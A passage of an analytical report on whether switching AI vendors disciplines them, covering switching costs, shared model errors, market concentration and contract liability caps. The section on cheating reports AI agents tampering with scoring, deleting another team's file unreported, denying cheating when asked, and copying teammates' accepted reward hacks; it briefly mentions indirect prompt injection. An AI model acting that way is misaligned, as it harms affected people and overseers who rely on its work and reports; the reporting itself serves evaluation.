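Researchers who count app users instead of payments see less movement between vendors. In mobile-app data from May 2023 to December 2025, every major release enlarged the whole market, with little sign that vendors took users from one another (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026). Free apps may explain the difference. People can try Gemini on a phone without deleting ChatGPT, but a second $20 charge gives them a reason to choose between the two.

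### Developers who can switch with one setting

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Developers pay by the token, a short fragment of text, and can change models by editing one name in their code. OpenRouter's records therefore show what customers do when switching takes almost no technical work.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily usage on OpenRouter from January to April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of the previous Sonnet model dropped immediately, but use of competitors' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly attracted heavy use without visibly reducing use of any other model. The two coding apps and two chat apps that Fradkin examined each used models from several vendors.

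He was puzzled that demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet persisted when switching looked so easy. Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Sonnet remained the most popular model in both coding apps. Sonnet may have been better in ways the test missed, the apps may have worked better with it, or people may have known the brand.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that replaced the earlier one, extends the OpenRouter data to December 2025 and adds records from Microsoft's cloud service Azure, whose customers are probably more established companies. Three of its four authors are affiliated with Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models. On OpenRouter, the ten leading models in December 2025 had about 60% of all use, and none of them had existed in February.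 Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point in the year.

The Azure customers were more settled. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies still relied on a single model for over 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies are mostly experimenting with the other models. The share using several models also overstates how many companies had tried several vendors on Azure, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones there at the time. A company using three models might have had one vendor. Trying a rival's model still gives a company some leverage over its current vendor, because the company then knows roughly what it would get by leaving.

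The same study tests how strongly customers respond to price when the model is identical. Many companies host the same open-weight models, so a developer can often get the same model from a cheaper host. Demirer and colleagues find that a host that cuts its price by 1% gains only about 1.1% more use, and part of that gain comes from OpenRouter's own software, which automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. Hosts differ in speed and in how they handle data, but some customers seem not to compare prices at all, even though switching is technically easy.

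Some developers stay with a model for a long time. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Its authors come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and from OpenRouter, which earns a fee on each use and benefits if developers want many models. About 40% of the people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it five months later. People who started later left much faster. The paper suggests that the early users had a task no previous model could do, and built their systems around the first model that could do it. Some DeepSeek users left and came back, apparently after trying the alternatives.

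They also report that models costing 10% less get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This doesn't necessarily contradict what Egan and colleagues found, because the figure compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better. It doesn't show what would happen if one vendor raised its price.

If the customers most invested in a model stay because it does a job they need done, they are less likely to act on behalf of third parties, since a fault that harms only outsiders doesn't affect how well the model does that job.

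### Companies that replace a working model

Most organisations that make decisions about other people use a model inside an application that staff or customers rely on, unlike consumers or developers trying out models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat, the technology news site that ran the survey, also holds conferences on AI infrastructure, so it has an interest in the subject, though not obviously in a particular result.

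Of those surveyed, 47% said that their company had replaced the model in a live system in the past 12 months while keeping the rest of the application. Among these:

- 70% needed at least several weeks of extra engineering to make the swap, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% said it took almost no effort.
- 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better.
- 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the old model.

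The survey counts any new model, including a newer one from the same vendor. Fradkin found that much of the move to a new Claude model on OpenRouter came from the previous Claude model. The 47% therefore can't be used to estimate how many companies left a vendor. It suggests that even an upgrade often takes weeks, and leaving for a competitor is unlikely to be easier.

Executives seem to expect a quicker switch. *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* (Flanigan, 2026) describes a survey of 542 US executives and other decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI. The software company Zapier commissioned it in early 2026. Of the respondents, 89% believed they could change vendors within four weeks, and 13% believed they could do it within a day. Two-thirds had already tried to move between AI platforms. Of those, only 42% reported a smooth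 transition, while 58% said the move failed or took much more effort than expected.

These answers conflict less than they appear to, because a migration can take twice the planned effort and still finish within a month. Some people who have tried to migrate are also optimistic. The 58% who had trouble make up about 38% of everyone surveyed, so at least 27% of all respondents had a bad experience and still thought they could switch within four weeks.

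In Zapier's survey, 47% of respondents said at least one key business function would stop working properly if their main AI vendor's service ended tomorrow, and another 27% said they relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. As precautions, about 44% use several vendors and 29% negotiate shorter or more flexible contracts. Zapier sells software that connects business applications to interchangeable AI models, so it profits when companies worry about lock-in and believe vendor-neutral software will solve it. But its results on failed migrations roughly match VentureBeat's, which makes them easier to believe.

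### Where the work comes from

*When the Model Retires (2026)* studied open-source applications that had to switch models because a vendor was withdrawing the one they used. It measured effort by the amount of code changed. The table gives the median for each kind of application.

| What the application relies on | Files changed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Tools or agents | 5 | 63 |
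| Retrieval (looking things up in stored documents) | 7 | 155 |
| A fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

More than three-quarters of the applications were of the simplest kind. In a smaller, hand-checked set, the three more complicated kinds needed between 224 and 411 lines of code. A system that decides benefit claims has to look up rules and read a claimant's file, so it is probably one of the more complicated kinds. A company can reduce the work by adding a software layer between the model and the rest of the application, but only about one migration in 25 added one.

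Counting lines of code leaves out the time people spend checking whether the new model works. Much of that time goes into prompts, the written instructions that tell a model what to do. Engineers adjust a prompt until one model responds well to it, but another model may respond differently. Several experiments have tested how much this matters, with mixed results. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the minimum that one model needed and ran them on others. Most still worked, but one model's prompt failed on all five of the others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), some models solved more chess puzzles with prompts tuned for a different model. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.

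*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models on judging whether one statement follows from another. Giving a model a prompt tuned for a different model lowered its accuracy by 1.4% on average, a drop most companies could accept, but it also changed about one answer in ten. At that rate, an office that decides 5,000 claims a day would decide nearly 500 of them differently. Some old errors would disappear and some new ones would appear, but overall accuracy would hardly change, so a manager who watched only the average would see no reason for concern.

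Together, these experiments suggest that prompts usually still work after a switch but occasionally fail badly. Finding out which has happened takes the most effort, and an office without good tests of its own can't do it easily.

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a company's own examples, and none of that training carries over to a new model. Marshall quotes Ren Zhang of PayPal as saying that with each new model "you have to now fine-tune again". PayPal now fine-tunes less, partly for that reason. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, says results depend more on the code that wraps a model and controls which tools it can use than on which of the leading models is chosen, so Box tests the code and the model together.

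Stored history can also discourage a customer from switching. A vendor charges much less for text it has recently processed and stored, while a new vendor has to process all of it again. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), sending the same 200,000-token history to a new vendor cost about 26 times the old vendor's discounted rate. But the new vendor's price was 44% below the old one's full price, and it gave its own discount once it had the history. Memory may matter more for individuals. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues from theory, without measurements, that someone who switches after confiding in an AI system for years would lose a listener that knows her, and that a right to take the history elsewhere would reduce this partly psychological loss. Lisa describes Google linking Gemini to users' email and photos,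 which is likely to create a similar attachment.

The effect of switching on staff habits is harder to measure. Flanigan lists retraining among the tasks of a migration, along with security reviews and rebuilding connections to other software. A caseworker who has learned which of the old system's answers to distrust has to learn this again with the new one, and until she does, she may miss errors she would have caught before.

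### The price of leaving is falling, and sometimes part of it is already paid

Switching models takes less work with experience. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), the software company Tursio reports that its first move to a new model took a couple of months. It then built tests to find which tasks failed, rewrote only the prompts for those tasks and tested again, which cut the time to a couple of weeks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will take over most of this work, including converting data and testing connections. On that view, lock-in will disappear where the only obstacle was the labour of switching, but remain where many separate parties have to move together.

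Vendors also force customers to do much of the work of switching even if they stay, because they retire old models. One company with more than a dozen AI products says in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) that vendors withdraw the models it uses roughly every 12 months, and that each time it must find, test and adapt to a replacement for every product affected. The vendor's own newer model is the obvious choice, but trying a competitor's adds relatively little work, since the customer has to retest everything anyway. Vendors may therefore take complaints about harmful faults most seriously shortly before a model retires, when they know the customer is about to choose again.

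The typical cost for a business currently seems to be in the middle range, where the threat of leaving should strengthen complaints. If a swap takes three engineers six weeks and each costs $4,000 a week, the total is $72,000. A small benefits office is worse off, because it may have no engineers and would have to pay a contractor, perhaps the vendor itself. If AI agents cut the cost to a few thousand dollars, leaving will become easier for everyone, but fewer customers will bother to document what went wrong.

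### Open-weight models

Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives warn that American companies adopting Chinese open-weight models would need years to remove them later, although open-weight models should be the easiest kind to leave because they don't tie the customer to the developer. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes the chairs' November 2026 report, which says that companies are adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, and gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs call this a security risk. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

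The chairs are arguing for restrictions, and a long removal time strengthens their case for acting early. Their estimate is also much longer than the weeks or months that companies report for replacing one model in one application. It could still be right for the whole economy, because companies customise open models partly by fine-tuning them, which is the most expensive kind of work to redo. A company may also be using an open model without knowing it, in software from a supplier, and would have to wait for the supplier to replace it.

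A customer using an open-weight model can move to another hosting company in minutes, but the new host runs the same model with the same faults. Getting rid of a fault means correcting or replacing the model, and then retesting. A customer that runs its own copy may never have paid the developer, in which case the developer loses no revenue when that customer leaves. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet their share of use on OpenRouter was usually well under half. Buyers evidently care about something besides price, but the data don't show whether this includes how a model treats the people affected by it.

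### Whether anyone leaves over harm

Companies mostly cite their own needs when explaining why they changed models. The company with a dozen products lists cost, poor performance in a new language, and expansion into a region where the old model isn't available. It chooses the replacement mainly on quality, speed and cost. Marshall names lower prices as one reason for swaps, though VentureBeat's survey had no question about this. When Zapier asked executives what worried them about depending on a vendor, their most common answers were moving data, relying too much on one company, declining service and sudden price rises. An executive might count a wrongly refused claim as "declining service", but only if they think the service is meant for the claimant.

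However, in 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures reported that 46% of companies cited security and safety as a reason for changing models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-focused company. The category is also broad, since a bank worried about leaks of its own data would choose the same answer as one worried about treating borrowers unfairly. Every model those companies were choosing between is now obsolete, and no later survey seems to have asked separately about harm to the buyer and harm to other people.

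Customers may also stay with a harmful product because they don't know enough about it. Many people say privacy matters to them but do little to protect it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) finds that, with AI assistants, this gap has more to do with whether users know a platform's policy on training with their data than with indifference. If consumers miss risks to themselves that are described in a vendor's published policy, a deployer can easily miss undocumented harm to strangers.

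Switching could itself reveal such harm. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) advises anyone changing models to replay past conversations through the new one first. A benefits office could do the same with last year's claims and list every case in which the two systems disagree. Some of these would be claims that the old system wrongly refused. But the engineer running the test wants to know whether the new system works as well as the old one, and the easiest way to measure that is to treat the old decisions as correct. She may then count the new system's correct approvals of those claims as errors, and adjust it until it refuses the same people.

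## Whether rival vendors' systems differ enough for switching to help

The new system may refuse the same people as the old one, even without any adjustment, because models from rival vendors often make the same mistakes. A deployer that switches gets rid of only the faults that the new model lacks. If every vendor's model has the same fault, vendors have little reason to fear losing customers over it, because customers can't avoid it by switching.

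### How often models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards. One, run by the AI platform Hugging Face, had 349 models answering about 12,000 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models answering about 14,000.

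Suppose models A and B answer 100 questions with four options each. A gets 30 wrong and B gets 25 wrong, including 15 questions that both get wrong. On 9 of those 15, both pick the same wrong option, so their agreement rate is 9/15, or 60%. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched on about 5, or 33%. Questions that either model got right don't count, so the rate can't be high just because both models are accurate.

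When two models both answered a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

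On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two equally accurate models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, and Kim and colleagues' regression implies an agreement rate of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. So as vendors improve their models, the remaining mistakes may become more alike. Some of this similarity could be harmless. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and good models may give those more often. The answer key may also be wrong in places.

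These models date from 2025 or earlier. A benefits office needs to know how many of the old system's errors the new one would repeat, which the agreement rate doesn't quite measure. The office can only approve or refuse a claim, so two systems that both get a claim wrong always agree. In the example, B repeats 15 of A's 30 errors and adds 10 new ones. Switching from A to B would help half of the people harmed by A's errors, even though the total number of errors would fall only from 30 to 25.

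Newer studies point in both directions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers are now known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar training methods as explanations. But it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people independently guessed random probabilities between 20% and 80% for a series of coin tosses, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.89. The high correlations between the models therefore don't show by themselves that the models share any fault.

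*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from the intended result. One group of models deviated on nearly the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12. Switching between those two would have replaced one set of faults with a largely different one, but switching within the other group would have helped little.

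*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) helps explain why such results vary. How much excess agreement a researcher finds depends on how much agreement she would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions she includes. For a buyer, running past cases through both systems is probably safer than relying on any general claim about similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends that audits measure how models' behaviour is related and check the result against actual failures.

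Such a comparison needs correct answers from a person. Kim and colleagues also tested the common practice of using one model to mark another's work. The judging model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An office that uses a third vendor's model to compare the old system with the new one may miss the faults that all three share.

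### Rejected everywhere

Shared faults do the most harm to people who are relying on a second chance. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that use language models to rank applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people independently and at random, the chance that all of them rejected a given applicant would be 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. If all 20 used the same model, they would all reject the same 75%. When each employer picked one of 20 models at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interview from any employer.

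Not all of that 20% were treated unfairly, because some were a poor fit for the job and sensible employers would all have turned them down. Shared rankings also affect who gets jobs more than how many people get them. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. Successful applicants got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the highest-ranked applicants received several offers and could choose.

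A benefits office has no fixed number of approvals, so nobody gains when it wrongly refuses the same claimant twice. The claimant can't take her claim to another office, but she can appeal. If the office uses a second vendor's model to review refusals, her appeal will also fail if both models make the same error.

Evidence from real employers suggests that sharing a vendor makes rejections more uniform. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) finds that employers using one vendor's screening algorithm rejected the same applicants more often than they would have if their decisions had been independent. In the largest earlier study of first-round screening in the United States, where employers probably used a mixture of methods and vendors, the share of people rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. The employers and applicants differed between the two data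 sets, so the shared algorithm may not be the only cause. Still, this is some of the best evidence that a choice of vendors can protect third parties, provided employers choose different ones.

*Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that when language models share biases, some groups are more likely than others to face rejection by every model. Past discrimination by human recruiters varied greatly between employers, so an applicant turned away by a prejudiced employer could try a fairer one. Trying another employer helps less if both have bought models with the same bias.

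### Where models clearly differ

The strongest evidence of differences between vendors comes from tests of cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the method, in which each of 20 models works through 25 scenarios, with repeated runs. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

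| Model | Vendor | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Switching vendors could cut cheating by more than 90% for a customer using Grok 4.7. But the version matters about as much as the company. A customer using Gemini 3.8 Flash could get most of the same improvement by moving to Gemini 4 Neon, also from Google. Someone who switched from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to Gemini 4 Hydrogen would probably see more cheating.

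Small gaps in the table mean little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Although the rates differ widely, the fault seems to be common to the whole industry. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

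Perhaps vendors' models share some faults and differ in others because the faults have different origins. Vendors train on much of the same public text, and *Monocultural Biases* cites research finding that this first stage of training is the most important source of models' biases. Cheating comes more from the later stage, when each vendor rewards its model for completing tasks. If so, switching should help more with cheating than with bias. This is only a rough guide, since other research finds that later training can also make models more alike. A third kind of fault comes from the deployer's own prompts, and the deployer takes it along to the next vendor.

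A model with a low cheating score may still cheat when it works in a team of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record). If a deployer replaces a cheating model but leaves its work in the shared record, the new model could copy the cheating.

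### Whether buyers can see the difference

Gray Swan's tracker publishes free results for each model and test environment. This is an advance because most public safety data comes from the vendors' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes in relaying a TechCrunch report. The tracker is partly meant to help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model.

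Buyers would still have to take some of Gray Swan's results on trust. They can't rerun the tests, because Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that vendors can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*, and OpenAI's models came first. This doesn't show that the results are biased, but a buyer choosing between OpenAI and a close competitor might reasonably want a second test.

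Knowing which score to use is also hard. The ranking of models changes for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page an agent reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it. An office that switches to reduce cheating could make its system easier to hijack. A general test of cheating also doesn't measure how often a system overlooks a disability record, so the office would have to measure that itself. If it bought a finished application, it might not even know which model's score to look up.

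Scores for whole companies are harder still to use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to how they report misuse. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators in 2025, so the fall doesn't measure exactly how much information companies withdrew. The 2024 rise is also hard to interpret, because companies could submit new information that year. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, although its total score was among the highest.

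IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, perhaps because business customers insist on disclosure. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and it finished in the middle group with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Wan and colleagues suspect that these five companies want to avoid a bad score but gain little from a very good one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores mainly reflect how much each company chooses to care about transparency, rather than industry-wide incentives. The pattern would probably be clearer if customers were rewarding openness much.

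Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. Information about use and effects matters most to third parties, because it would reveal a pattern of wrongful refusals. On many of these subjects, Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure.

A buyer also can't treat openness as a sign of good behaviour. OpenAI ranked second to last for transparency in 2025 among the six companies in all three editions, and a year later its models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Similarly, a vendor can have better safety policies than its rivals and still know little about what a deployer does with its model. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in its summer 2026 safety index. Krishan (2026) reports in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked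 to a Strike* that the reviewers also criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". When asked about a reported link between Anthropic's system and a strike on a girls' school in Iran, the company's chief executive conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

### Few vendors and locked-in customers

Customers are also less likely to find a model without a given fault if only a few companies make models. The usual measure of market concentration is the sum of the squared market shares. It is 1 when one company has the whole market and 0.1 when ten companies have equal shares. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 0.18 is highly concentrated.

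*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports how developers' requests were divided among 16 families of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. The data come from AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to hosting companies, and several of the researchers work for the team behind it. DeepSeek-V3/R1 received 32.0% of the requests, DeepSeek-V3.2 about 25.3%, and the third most popular family 12.7%. Squaring all 16 shares and adding them, a standard way to measure concentration, gives 0.202, of which the 13 smaller families contribute about 0.02. Five equally popular families would give about the same total.

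That understates the concentration because one developer made both leading models. Counting them together adds twice the product of their shares, or 0.162, and raises the index to at least 0.36. This is more concentrated than a market of three equal developers. AI Ping's customers are mostly in China, so the figure can't represent American businesses. The card-payment study of American consumers followed four vendors. If those four received nearly all the payments, the index would be at least about 0.25 whatever their shares, because four equal shares give the lowest possible value.

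Even those vendors are not fully independent. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, although Google also competes with it, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft both sell other companies' models through their cloud services, so a customer that changes vendors may keep paying the same cloud company. That company then has little reason to press either vendor to fix a fault.

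Customers in a market with few vendors may still be able to switch easily. DeepSeek dominated AI Ping's traffic, but 23 hosting companies offered its most popular model, and a developer could try a rival's model through the same service. That developer can leave easily but has few independently made models to choose from. Conversely, a company that has fine-tuned one model may be stuck with it even when hundreds of others are on sale.

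Technical formats can also lock customers in. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, on average, about 12 offered each model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, but fewer than 4 did through one compatible with Anthropic's. Customers whose software is written for Anthropic's format therefore have far fewer hosts to switch to.

Increasing competition between developers and lowering switching costs are separate remedies, and neither guarantees that the systems differ. A market with 23 hosts selling one model, or 50 applications built on it, can have a low concentration index even if all the products make the same mistakes.

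### The same model from different hosts

A company that hosts an open-weight model can add faults of its own. Li and colleagues found that hosts mostly charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models, but differed much more in speed, how much text a model could take in at once, and what happened when something went wrong. The share of requests that got a slow response ranged from less than 0.3% on some hosts to nearly 5% on others.

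Two of these differences could cause a wrongful refusal. A host that accepts less text than the developer does may be unable to process a long claim file, and if the office's software shortens the file to fit, it may cut the disability record. Some hosts also returned an empty reply marked as a success when a request had failed. Software used to check whether the file mentions a disability, if it treats an empty reply as "no", would then apply the wrong income rule without showing an error message.

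A host may also change the model, for example by storing its numbers less precisely to save memory, or by adding filters. Li and colleagues did not test whether the answers or their safety differed between hosts, so their study doesn't show how often these changes matter. They found that a host's speed changed within weeks, so a comparison made at purchase may soon be out of date.

The variety among hosts is partly useful to a deployer trying to trace a fault. The office can send the same hundred claims to the same model at two hosts. If the wrongful refusals disappear at the second host, the first probably caused them, and switching to the second solves the problem. If they remain, the cause is more likely the model or the office's own instructions, and changing hosts will not help.

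## What contracts and procurement rules make vendors answer for

Once a deployer has traced a fault to its vendor, their contract largely determines what the vendor owes. The standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google usually limit this to a year's fees, and do not clearly require the vendor to explain a wrongful refusal or repair its cause. Some government buyers get better terms, but these mostly keep the service running or make it easier to leave the vendor.

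### What three large vendors promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers take the service "as is". Anthropic doesn't promise accurate outputs, and customers must judge whether the outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first. In the May 2025 version of its standard business agreement, OpenAI went a little further by promising that its services would match their documentation in all important respects, but it explicitly declined to guarantee that it would correct defects. A version of Google Cloud's main agreement from before October 2025 contains no promise about output quality.

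A benefits office would struggle to rely on OpenAI's promise. Documentation might list how much text a model accepts, but it is unlikely to state that the model never overlooks a disability record. A wrongful refusal of benefits may therefore not breach the contract.

The last column of the table covers the version of OpenAI's agreement that the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, approved in April 2026.

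| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI, standard | Google Cloud | OpenAI, federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None | Matches its documentation | None in the main agreement | Matches its documentation |
| Outsiders' claims the vendor covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
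| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud, infringing the customer's intellectual property | The standard exceptions, plus fraud and negligent injury or death |
| Can the vendor leave without cause? | Yes, with 30 days' notice | No | Yes, with 30 days' notice | No |

OpenAI's current standard agreement, dated 1 January 2026, keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The changes that Google Cloud lists for February to June 2026 concern billing, product names and which products the agreement covers.

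These terms are probably more generous than most. The contract-analysis company TermScout found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. Only 33% covered customers against intellectual-property claims, and 17% promised that the product would match its documentation. Stanford's CodeX centre published these figures in March 2025.

Information about faults mostly goes from the customer to the vendor. Anthropic and OpenAI both require customers to report a compromised account, and federal agencies using OpenAI's specially accredited service must also report notable spikes in severe abuse. Neither company's main agreement requires it to warn customers about a harmful fault that someone else has found, though separate data-protection agreements cover leaks of personal data. If 100 of a vendor's 1,000 clients find a fault and leave, the main agreements don't require the vendor to tell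 the other 900.

### Copyright claims and wrongful refusals

The vendors do accept open-ended responsibility for one kind of harmful output, text that infringes a copyright. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), if someone sues a business customer over such text, OpenAI defends the customer and pays any damages, and the liability cap doesn't apply. The customer loses this protection if it switched off or ignored OpenAI's safety features, or should have known that the text was infringing. So a vendor can accept liability for its model's outputs and still give customers a reason to use the model carefully.

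Competition may explain why vendors chose to cover copyright claims. Between September and December 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would protect business customers against copyright claims over AI outputs. Their customers feared those lawsuits and could choose a vendor that offered protection. This looks like market discipline working on a risk that customers themselves faced. But the timing doesn't prove that competition was the cause, and copyright was also an easier risk for vendors to accept. They already faced lawsuits over their training data, and they could spread the cost over many customers who faced similar risks. The damage from a wrongful refusal depends far more than copyright risk does on how the deployer uses the output.

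Indemnities also run from the customer to the vendor. Under OpenAI's standard terms, a customer that builds an application must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim related to that application. If someone wrongly refused benefits managed to sue OpenAI, the benefits office could therefore have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. The cap wouldn't limit that bill, because it doesn't apply to indemnities. This exception applies to both sides, but OpenAI's indemnity covers only intellectual property, while the customer's covers any harm its application allegedly caused. Google has a similar clause, with exclusions that might narrow it. Anthropic's is more limited and covers claims about the customer's data or about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

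The office therefore answers for the model much as an employer answers for an employee under vicarious liability, except that it can't correct the model the way it could retrain a caseworker. OpenAI makes customers responsible for overseeing agents that act on their behalf and for what those agents do.

The claimant gets nothing directly from these terms. OpenAI's and Google Cloud's agreements both give outsiders no rights. Both also state that neither party is the other's agent, and the case against Workday rests on agency. Such a clause probably won't settle whether a vendor is an agent, since American courts look at how the parties actually work together as well as what they call themselves.

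### What a cap of one year's fees is worth

Suppose an office pays $200,000 a year for a system whose errors cost it $5m in arrears, legal fees and staff time. If the cap applies, the office can recover at most $200,000, or 4% of the loss. If it has been a customer for only three months, it has paid $50,000 and can recover at most that amount, or 1% of the loss.

OpenAI's wording could reduce the figure further. It counts what the customer paid in the 12 months before "the event giving rise to liability". If the fault was there from the first day, OpenAI could argue that the event was the launch, when the office had paid little. The office would reply that each wrongful refusal was a separate event.

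To get even the capped amount, the office has to show that the vendor broke a promise or was otherwise at fault, and that the contract covers that kind of loss. Anthropic excludes indirect losses and the cost of buying a substitute. If replacing the system takes $72,000 of engineering work, as in the earlier example, the office would probably have to pay for it.

The cap can also change whether a repair is worthwhile for the vendor. Suppose 50 clients each lose $5m to the same fault, which the vendor could have prevented for $5m. Without a cap, the vendor faces claims of $250m, so a 2% chance of having to pay them would justify the repair. With the cap, it would owe at most $10m, so the chance of having to pay would need to reach 50%.

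For some customers, the cap makes leaving a bigger threat than suing. If the vendor keeps 20% of the $200,000 as margin each year and the client would otherwise have stayed forever, the client is worth $400,000 at the 10% discount rate used earlier, which is twice the cap. But if 30% of clients leave every year anyway, a client is worth only $100,000, and the possible claim is the larger threat. Customers would need both threats to be credible, because which one matters more depends on how many clients leave for reasons unrelated to harm.

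Price competition reduces both what a vendor loses when a client leaves and the most it could owe in compensation. If a client moves to a vendor charging a tenth as much, its yearly fees fall to $20,000 and the most it can recover falls to 0.4% of the same $5m loss, even though the lower price doesn't reduce the harm to claimants.

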